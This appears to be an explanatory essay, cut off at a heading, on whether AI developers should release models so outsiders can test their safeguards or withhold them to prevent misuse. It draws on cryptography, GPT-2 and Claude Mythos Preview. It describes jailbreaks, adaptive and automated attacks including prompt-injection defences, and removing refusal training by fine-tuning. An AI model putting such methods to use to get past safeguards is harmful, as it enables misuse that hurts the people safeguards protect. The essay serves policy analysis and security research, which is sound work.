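# Releasing AI models to test their robustness, or withholding them to prevent misuse

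## Ways of releasing a model, and what counts as breaking one

After training a capable AI model, a developer has to decide who may use it and on what terms. The knowledge of biology or computer security that makes a model useful to a laboratory or a software firm can also help someone who means harm, so developers add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. It is hard to know how well a safeguard works until people try to defeat it. Releasing a model widely lets many people try, which gives the developer a chance to find and fix flaws, but it also makes the model available to anyone who wants to misuse it. If the developer withholds the model, it keeps it from those people but loses most of the testing, and may end up trusting safeguards that nobody has seriously attacked.

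OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its text generator GPT-2 in steps in 2019, and its rival Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in 2026. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts both episodes. By November 2026 some staff wanted tighter limits. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described a debate at both companies over whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and keep them for internal use.

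### Four ways to release a model

Developers can release a model to varying degrees, though public argument tends to treat release as either open or closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels between fully closed and fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, lists seven. Four are enough to discuss who can break a model: internal use only, restricted access for selected people or organisations, general access through the developer's own service, and open weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. A developer that releases them lets anyone copy, run and alter the model.

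These options differ in how much an attacker can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls access white-box when the attacker can see the model's design and parameters, its internal states, and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the output, which may be the finished text alone or the text with the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word.

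| Option | Who can attack the model | What they can see | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Employees, and intruders in the company's systems | Whatever their permissions allow, up to the parameters | Yes, unless someone has stolen the weights |
| Restricted access | Approved people and organisations | Usually outputs; more by agreement | Yes, user by user |
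| General access | Anyone with an account | Outputs, sometimes scores | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | Everything, including the parameters | No |

Keeping a model internal prevents public access, but employees can still misuse it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, built to comply with any request. They may also give these systems permissions that no customer gets, such as launching training runs or writing to experimental code. An employee with the right access could use such a system to cause harm, deliberately or through a badly written prompt. Without user reports or independent research, outsiders would know only what the company chose to disclose. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, who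 also attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models. Theft is another risk, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

Developers can restrict access to only some of a model's capabilities. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI limited access to the advanced cybersecurity features of its GPT-6 Astra model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Whether a model counts as released therefore depends on which set of safeguards is meant, and one model can appear in two rows of the table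 at once.

General access lets in far more attackers, but the developer still runs the model on machines it controls. It can watch for misuse, suspend accounts, and deploy a repair to every user at once. It can also shut down the service, though users keep the answers they have already received. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 for all its customers after a government order, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. This gives an attacker more options than a chat window does.

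A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models have "no undo button". Hosting sites can hinder casual users by taking a model down, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Licence terms are also weak protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Users can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it again, and filters or account checks on the developer's servers do not apply to copies on other people's computers. For models with dangerous capabilities, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Attackers can also study a released model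 to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release, which is a reason to go slowly. In a staged release, the developer expands access by model size or by group of users, and reviews what has happened after each step before taking the next.

### The model, its safeguards and its flaws

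A developer can decide whether to give people access to a model separately from whether to reveal how its safeguards work. Anyone who finds a flaw makes another separate decision about whether to publish it.

In the tests behind *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of a safeguard for one of Anthropic's models, the researchers described the system's architecture to the people attacking it but did not give them the weights. Testers in computer security have long assumed that the attacker knows the design, because a safeguard that works only while its design is secret fails once the design leaks. Nasr and colleagues make the same assumption when they test defences for language models.

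Researchers can report a flaw to a model's developer privately, so the developer can fix it without the public learning how to exploit it. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security holes, where researchers can submit ways to bypass the model's cybersecurity safeguards for the company to review.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about a system rather than to the system itself. This information includes documentation, source code, training data and the findings of the developer's own tests. It lets an auditor criticise the developer's methods but not run attacks. Auditors with only black-box access can run attacks, but they cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter intervened, because the two look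 alike from outside. The paper also describes "de facto white-box access", under which auditors can run any analysis on the parameters but cannot copy them. In principle, therefore, close inspection of a model does not require open weights.

### What counts as a break

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that will discuss any novel but must never give away an ending. The shop has three safeguards. The developer has trained the model to refuse when customers ask how a book ends. A safety classifier, a separate AI system, checks requests and answers and blocks any it classifies as containing a spoiler. Staff also monitor accounts that repeatedly ask about last chapters.

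A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. A narrow jailbreak extracts the ending of one particular thriller and nothing else, while a universal jailbreak works for every novel in the shop, and so unblocks the whole class of behaviour that the safeguards exist to prevent. A cautious shop might also set its classifier to block talk of plot twists in general, even though most of it spoils nothing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this buffer a safety margin, and counts a jailbreak that reaches only into the margin as minor. The margin also means that honest customers meet more refusals.

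Red teaming is attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its flaws. The bookshop might invite twenty customers to spend an evening trying to extract endings from its chatbot. To interpret the result, the shop needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they know, what they have access to, and how much time and money they have. A chatbot can withstand one kind of attacker and fail against another. One threat model might describe an impatient reader who has an hour and wants a single ending through the public chat window, while another describes a rival who has a month, a budget and a copy of the classifier, and wants every ending in the catalogue.

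The shop also has to choose between a static test and an adaptive attack. A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks, perhaps 200 prompts that worked on other chatbots last year. In an adaptive attack, the tester studies what this chatbot's defences block and adjusts. A developer can pass a static test by blocking the prompts on the list, so the two kinds of test can give very different results for the same system.

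Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or of target tasks on which an attack works. Suppose the shop's testers try ten prompts on each of 20 novels, and four of the 200 prompts get the chatbot to reveal an ending, each for a different novel. The rate is 2% of attempts but 20% of novels. Readers need both figures to judge the chatbot accurately.

An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed than the success rate for a single attempt suggests. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In its Second Key Update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success of sophisticated attackers against AI safeguards at about half when they had ten attempts. Under this formula, that implies a success rate of under 7% per attempt and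 99.9% over a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not independent, however. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chances, but some targets may resist every method they know, which lowers them. The calculation is still a good reason to distrust any attack success rate reported without the number of attempts.

### Robustness and capability

The bookshop example concerns only robustness, meaning how hard the safeguards are to defeat. How much harm follows if someone defeats them depends on the model's capability. A chatbot that reveals spoilers because its safeguards are very weak is a nuisance, but a model that could help an expert attack a power grid is a serious danger even if its safeguards rarely fail.

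*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) shows how testers can measure a model's capability separately from its safeguards. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received several versions of one OpenAI model that differed only in their safeguards. To measure capability, it used a version with the biological safeguards removed, which scored 69.8% on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. On the same test, the versions with full production safeguards refused every request. An early version with the classifiers switched off, which had only the model's own training as a safeguard, refused 2.1% of requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request without the classifiers.

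A perfect refusal score on a set of test requests shows that the safeguards respond to plain requests, but not whether they withstand attempts to persuade the model, because nobody in that test tried. SecureBio itself notes that jailbreaks could bypass the classifiers. The capability score doesn't have this limitation, because it came from a version without safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's safety documentation for the model, likewise covers capabilities and safeguards in separate chapters.

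The harm that matters for a release decision is the marginal risk, the harm that the release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. A draft scale that Anthropic published in 2026 for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks uses the same idea. It scores how much a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools separately from how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If that gain is zero, the other factors aren't scored. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell when it became public in December 2021 would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

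A release decision needs both measurements, but how much each one matters depends on how the model is released. If the model runs behind the developer's own service, strong safeguards can make up for some dangerous capability, and the developer can repair them when they fail. With open weights, it is prudent to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, so the decision depends almost entirely on what the model can do without them. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained versions of them for harmful use and reported that even these did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Developers can also lower the capability itself by filtering harmful material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can be ten times as effective at preventing malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though it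 may also remove some useful knowledge from the model.

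## The case for letting outsiders try to break models

The most developed case for letting outsiders attack models comes from cryptographers and from researchers in adversarial machine learning, who study how to make AI systems fail. They start from an assumption about secrecy that is older than computers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that no harm would follow if the enemy captured it. The system included the tables, the machines, and the code dictionary that the French army then used, but not the key, the short piece of information that the correspondents agree on and can change. Many officers needed a copy of the dictionary, so any engagement could put one in enemy hands, even without a traitor. Correspondents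 can replace a lost key far more easily than an army can replace all its dictionaries.

Security people call the opposite approach "security through obscurity", meaning protection that lasts only while attackers do not know how the system works. The mathematician Claude Shannon assumed instead that "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes that any secret is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace.

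Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to machine learning. They accept that a defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A random choice made afresh on each run can meet both conditions. Adding the same random quantity to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find that quantity by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

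Language models fit these conditions badly. A model's training to refuse is spread through its parameters, so the developer has no key to change after a leak, and attackers learn something about the model's limits from every refusal. Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy helped MELON, a defence that uses a hidden prompt to detect malicious instructions planted in material an AI system reads. Secrecy helped a little, but their automated attack still succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence, compared with 95% with it.

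The principle doesn't require anyone to publish. Petitcolas points out on his website that designers need only treat the method as public while creating it, and a developer could do that without releasing anything. Kerckhoffs himself went further, urging the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, students could pass on to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy.

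### Why cryptographers wait for public attack

Kerckhoffs was astonished that professors recommended wartime ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He attributed their confidence partly to a lack of practice, because the state had closed the offices that used to open and decipher private letters, and the study of codes had been neglected. He also described how, during the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch reached the ministry on a Sunday, when the official who held the key was away. The minister gave it to his son, a staff officer, who read it within hours without the key.

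In *Schneier's Law*, the security writer Bruce Schneier says that anyone, from a beginner to the best cryptographer, can devise a cipher that he himself cannot break, an idea he traces back at least to Charles Babbage in 1864. A designer's own failure to break a system is therefore very weak evidence that it is secure. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day, then broke the client's repaired version in two days. One favourable review also adds less evidence of security than people tend to think. Schneier writes that a competent analyst can break most weak designs after a short review, but that in most cases nobody ever looks again at the weak designs that survive it.

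Cryptographers came to trust designs that many capable outsiders had attacked in public and failed to break. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wanted a new standard cipher, it accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and asked researchers to analyse them. It then cut the list to five, invited more analysis, and chose the design that became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which governments now use on their networks.

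NIST later ran a similar process for ciphers meant to resist quantum computers, and its record gives some idea of how much public attack can establish. Bernstein (2023) counted 69 first-round submissions and found that researchers had since broken 48% of them, meaning that the smallest version was easier to break than the 128-bit version of AES. Surviving the first round was a good sign, but 25% of the submissions that did so were broken later. The rate was higher among the designs that NIST picked, at 36%, perhaps because attackers concentrated on them.

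Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, recounts how two cryptographers broke SIKE, one of the broken schemes that had lasted longest, just after it had advanced to the fourth round. According to *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), a discussion on NIST's mailing list, their program needed about 62 minutes on a single processor core to break a version that experts had thought strong enough for NIST's lowest security level. Researchers attacking SIKE in public had missed the flaw through three rounds, but they found it before SIKE became a standard.

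The radio standard TETRA, which police forces, armies and power companies use around the world, had the opposite history. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) created its ciphers in the 1990s and for more than 25 years showed them only to people who signed a non-disclosure agreement. As the journalist Kim Zetter recounts in *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*, three researchers from the Dutch firm Midnight Blue bought a Motorola radio online and extracted the ciphers from it. One cipher, TEA1, supposedly had an 80-bit key but reduced it to 32 bits. That cuts the number of possible keys from about 10^24 to about 4.3 billion, and the researchers could find the right one in under a minute on an ordinary laptop. The designers had weakened the cipher on purpose to satisfy export rules, and customers did not know.

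In October 2023 ETSI's members agreed to publish all the ciphers. ETSI (2023) gave the same reason cryptographers give, that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a design is widely used.

TETRA is a somewhat less clear example than its critics suggest. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible, told Zetter that apart from TEA1's short key, the flaws were in the protocol, which ETSI had published. The secret ciphers may have discouraged researchers from studying the rest of the system. Still, publishing a design does not ensure that anyone competent will examine it closely, even over decades.

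### Claims that other people can test

Researchers in adversarial machine learning reached similar conclusions through their work on image classifiers. They study adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often invisibly, so that the classifier mislabels them. By 2018 a series of defences had failed soon after publication, and two papers by overlapping groups of researchers set out what a credible claim of robustness requires.

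A robustness claim first needs a precise threat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits can always win. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a claim complete enough that any outsider can see what would refute it: the classifier keeps 90% accuracy when the attacker knows everything about it and may change each pixel by at most 0.031 of its full range. For the bookshop's chatbot, a comparable claim might be that someone who knows the design and spends a month at the public chat window will extract the endings of no more than five of the thousand books in its catalogue.

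Carlini and colleagues say that an attack that goes beyond the limits the defender stated may be useful research, but it does not refute the defender's claim, which covered only attacks within those limits.

Outsiders also need a model to attack. Athalye and colleagues say that releasing source code and a trained model, alongside the threat model, is perhaps the most useful way to make a claim testable. Only four of the nine defences they examined had complete code available, and they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them. Carlini and colleagues add that a short conference paper often cannot describe a defence fully, so the code serves as the definitive account. They also note that many researchers lack the resources to train the model again. Researchers should release the same model they tested, because results from a different one may not be comparable.

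Athalye and colleagues ask for all this because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. No experiment can show that directly. The best evidence is that able people tried hard to break the system and failed, and readers can only judge how hard they tried if others can examine the claim and the system.

### Many attackers who differ from one another

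Even if a developer employs able attackers, Carlini and colleagues are doubtful about relying on a system's own builders to test it, because attacks often fail through correctable mistakes in how they were applied, and such mistakes are hard to notice. Someone who has spent months on a defence is likely to take a failed attack as good news and stop looking, while a rival has good reason to check the attack and try again.

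A larger group of testers is also more likely to find flaws, particularly if its members know different things. Suppose only one person in 200 has the background to see a certain flaw, perhaps because it involves a rare language or an obscure area of chemistry. A randomly chosen team of 20 has about a 10% chance of including such a person, while a crowd of 500 has a 92% chance. A real internal team may do worse than the random one, because companies tend to hire people with similar training, and adding another person who thinks like the rest hardly helps.

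Independence also affects whether people believe the result. The Midnight Blue researchers noticed an odd component in another TETRA cipher, TEA3. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers about it, and they told him it was not a weakness. Zetter objected that they would say so either way. Zetter then spoke to Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum, who had examined the component with his team. Leander thought it very poorly designed but could not see a way to exploit it. The two answers were similar, but people who distrusted the government had more reason to accept Leander's.

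Developers now have automated attackers, which cost less than crowds of human testers. These were enough for image classifiers, where Nasr and colleagues recall that simple programs broke defences far more effectively than any person could. Text is harder to attack automatically because it comes in separate words, and a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. One well-known method needs 256,000 queries to optimise a string of about 20 word fragments.

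Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time, often with little feedback from the system. They conclude that companies should keep using human attackers and tell them what defences are in place. They ask academic researchers to spend some time attacking their own defences by hand, publish the code, and make the defences easy for others to query.

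The comparison is between a whole crowd and one program, so it does not show that a typical person beats the program. It also dates from October 2025, and Nasr and colleagues limit their conclusion to the present. Better automated attackers could overturn it. A developer could then do more of the testing in-house, although it would still be evaluating its own model.

### Where the comparison with ciphers breaks down

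A cipher in a competition is not protecting anything yet, so when cryptographers broke SIKE, no bank or ministry had its messages exposed, and NIST could turn to other candidates. But a released AI model is already in use while people test it. Someone who gets past its safeguards may immediately get harmful help, and the developer cannot take it back.

Athalye and colleagues developed their advice on testable claims while attacking classifiers that sort small images into categories, and nobody could do much damage with a copy of one. Applied literally to a highly capable language model, their advice to publish the trained model would mean releasing its weights openly, with the risk of misuse that brings.

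Some security researchers who favour openness saw the difficulty early. Researchers at Endgame, a security firm that later joined forces with Elastic, wrote *Why we release our security research* the week after OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would hold back the full GPT-2. They had released tools that attackers could misuse, including a program that learns to disguise malicious software and a model for detecting it. They defended those releases by pointing out that attackers already had easier and cheaper methods, and that each release described the defences.

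They thought generative models were different from ordinary software. A company can patch a software flaw, but a convincing fake exploits human perception, and there will always be "unpatched" people who are new to the internet. They accepted that states could rebuild GPT-2, but still doubted that every unskilled attacker should have it. They wrote that not every model needs to be readily available for the field to advance.

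AI models also change faster than ciphers. A standard cipher stays the same for decades, so each year of failed attacks adds to the evidence that it is secure. Developers replace AI models within months and change the safeguards in between, so a result against the old version may not hold for the new one. Cryptographers could also choose among ciphers that had survived attack, but Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be faulty. A public contest is less useful if no defence survives it.

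Advocates of openness reply, with good reason, that someone will look for the flaws anyway. When Murgatroyd told Zetter that ETSI knew of no attacks on TETRA, Zetter answered, "An intelligence agency isn't going to tell you they're exploiting it." Murgatroyd agreed. A criminal or a spy who finds a weakness keeps it secret, so one would expect no reports whether or not the system is secure. Nasr and colleagues make a related argument for publishing their attack methods. They admit that people could misuse the methods, but think that without public tools for strong testing, developers will keep deploying defences that only appear robust.

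The strength of the reply depends on whether attackers can reach the system. Anyone could buy a TETRA radio, so secrecy hindered rule-abiding researchers more than spies. Much the same is true of a chatbot that anyone with an account can use but whose developer forbids or discourages outside testing. But if a company keeps a model internal, outsiders cannot search for its jailbreaks, because they cannot send it prompts unless they steal the weights or recruit an employee. Its untested flaws become dangerous mainly if it leaks or the company later releases it. The reply is therefore a good argument for thorough outside testing before release, but a weaker one for releasing the model in order to test it.

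### Who needs access

Most of the argument so far concerns people who are capable, independent and free to report what they find, a smaller group than the public. Athalye and colleagues say that a convincing threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the system's architecture and training method and can query it, though the defender might keep the weights secret. A developer could give chosen outsiders this information and query access without opening the model to everyone.

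Outside researchers' freedom to report what they find matters as much as their access. Zetter suggested to Murgatroyd that ETSI let independent researchers study its secret ciphers and, after giving it time to make repairs, publish their findings but not the ciphers themselves. Murgatroyd saw nothing wrong with the idea. Zetter pointed out that if researchers have no right to publish, an organisation can thank them and send them away.

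The argument from numbers does favour wider access. A developer cannot know in advance who will spot a strange flaw, and any selection process may screen out the person with the unusual background. But a developer can recruit many testers without a general release. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which participants attacked defences in prepared scenarios, and nobody had to put a dangerous new model on the market to recruit them. A developer could also place its safeguards around a less capable model and invite anyone to attack that. The results would be only a rough guide, since a more capable model may be able to interpret disguised requests that a weaker one cannot.

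Ordinary use of a model is a poor substitute for deliberately trying to break it. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails, on average, once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a billion, which a popular service could reach, would have about a 63% chance. Ordinary use after a wide release can therefore expose rare accidents if users notice and report them, but it is less likely to expose jailbreaks, because many depend on wording that hardly anyone would type by chance.

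## The case for holding models back

People who want to hold capable models back can accept that a release would reveal flaws, but they object mostly to the timing. Someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards can use it the same day, while the developer has to learn of the flaw, understand it, fix it and get the fix to everyone who needs it.

Suppose a customer of the bookshop finds a universal jailbreak on Monday and the shop repairs its chatbot on Friday. The repair improves the chatbot, but it can't take back the endings of novels that leaked during the week. Those leaks do little harm, but if the chatbot had helped someone break into a hospital's computers, the repair would not undo the harm to patients.

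The harm from finding flaws by releasing a model is roughly the number of harmful uses per day, times the harm from each, times the days until the repair reaches everyone. A developer that hosts its own model can keep the number of days small, but with open weights the number has no limit because old copies keep working. If a single misuse could kill thousands of people, the harm from even a few days may outweigh the benefit of the testing.

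### What publication gives to attackers and defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out what determines whether publishing AI research helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps those trying to prevent it. They considered AI research in general, which includes ideas and code as well as trained models.

To judge how much publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe start with "counterfactual possession", meaning whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from each other. If so, publication adds little harm. Researchers often say that another group is about to publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count this. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is a good rule if other groups might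 follow the example, but weaker advice for a company whose rivals will release regardless, since holding back may then hurt the company and prevent very little misuse.

Attackers must also be able to use what they get. This depends on whether they read and understand the research, how much more skill and money they would need to act on it, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack, as when a detector's design helps people evade it.

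Publication most helps attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls into it depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and trained weights help people who could not afford the training. This partly answers the claim that serious attackers will manage anyway. The Endgame researchers had already made a similar point about states and unskilled attackers.

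Defenders, too, gain only if they did not already have the knowledge and can put it to use. Sometimes the main benefit is a warning, which is redundant if the technology has one obvious misuse that everyone responsible already knows about. The benefit also depends on how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to get people to adopt it. There may be no effective solution if the weakness comes from the basic way a system works rather than a superficial mistake, if defenders cannot detect the attack, or if the attack is strong enough to overwhelm any defence. Adoption is easier when one company can change its website for everybody than when millions of people have to replace their locks. All these factors matter more when the possible harm is larger, whether they favour publishing or withholding.

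### Why AI differs from software

Disclosure works well for ordinary software flaws because they have nearly all the features that favour it. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers can also find such flaws fairly easily on their own, so secrecy offers less protection. It therefore makes sense for security researchers to warn the vendor, wait a while and then publish.

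Publishing vulnerabilities, a common practice in computer security, can do damage in other fields. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was for each building to give up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb, but it doesn't help a neighbouring country protect itself from one.

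Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI is often closer to the locks than to the software, because its misuse tends to exploit the way people live rather than a mistake in code. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Some people suggest warning the public about machine-written text, but that could also lead readers to distrust true information.

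Automated detection offers only limited protection against misuse. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, which generates fake news articles, to study the threat and develop a detector. When they discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until they retrained the detector on many of those too. A detector for fake voices might work in principle, but somebody would have to monitor private calls.

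The defenders in such cases are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, who would probably have made the relevant discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it in "a significant fraction of cases", and that this happens more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a publication could help misuse more than it prevents it and still be worthwhile.

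By these criteria, a jailbreak of a hosted model falls between a software flaw and a master key. The developer can repair the model for every user at once, as it would a website. But there may be no single mistake to correct, and a repair that blocks one wording may not block others.

### GPT-2, 2019

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to an argument that OpenAI had started in February 2019 with *Better language models and their implications*, which announced GPT-2. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write coherent paragraphs. The company published a small version and withheld the full model, calling this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, the company was worried that people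 would use the larger models to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media.

OpenAI released the model in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it gave four research organisations access to the unreleased model to study how readily people believed its text, how extremists might use it, what biases it had and whether software could detect its output.

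Critics objected to OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first said that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he said that they were dangerous and that researchers needed open access to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, which made OpenAI's delay look excessive, but the comparison applies only if somebody can patch the flaw.

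*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) argues that showing a problem can be solved is perhaps the most important step in developing a technology. By that reasoning, OpenAI had already revealed a good deal the day it announced GPT-2. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. But these groups were mostly people with the skill to build such a model, so their success did not show that an ordinary spammer could have done the same.

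Studies done between the stages of GPT-2's release produced some useful evidence. In a Cornell University survey, text from the full model received a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version and 6.07 for the one from May. OpenAI treated the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written, a detector that caught 95% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 590 articles, 495 of them written by people.

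In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or documentation for doing so and no instances of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The finding fits the critics' view that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, but it could also mean that the delay discouraged misuse, or that the text was still too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI thought better generators would be more tempting to misuse. We can't tell how much misuse the delay prevented without comparing GPT-2 to a similar model released all at once.

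MIT Technology Review quoted Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, as saying that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. For that purpose, it mattered less whether GPT-2 itself was dangerous. But a staged release works only if the developer controls the later stages. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but according to Solaiman, someone leaked them after 12 days.

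### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Seven years later, Anthropic described a much more concrete danger. On 7 April 2026, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

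Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. Its paper *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could turn flaws into working exploits, or methods of breaking in, and combine these into complete attacks. The paper gives this as a primary motive for the restricted release. Its co-authors include Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, whose earlier work supports much of the case for opening models to public attack. An unnamed person in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that the model also needed less detailed instructions than earlier ones. If so, a general release would have helped less skilled attackers too.

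Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes the decision "largely" to these abilities. It also states that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing severe risks, did not require the restriction. The decision was at Anthropic's discretion, and an outsider could not have predicted it from those rules.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that maintain important software also received access, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it moved the partners into a wider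 programme that has three levels of access and accepts applications from security professionals.

Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and wanted to give defenders a head start so that the makers of essential software could repair it first. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, Anthropic was choosing who received the knowledge and when.

Repairs turned out to be slow, which is probably the best evidence the episode offers advocates of withholding. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. It was early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, and Anthropic was probably missing some unannounced fixes. Even so, some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Shevlane and Dafoe had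 treated software as the field where repair is easiest, but that depended partly on people finding flaws no faster than others could handle them. A model that finds thousands within weeks removes this condition.

### Checking a danger from outside

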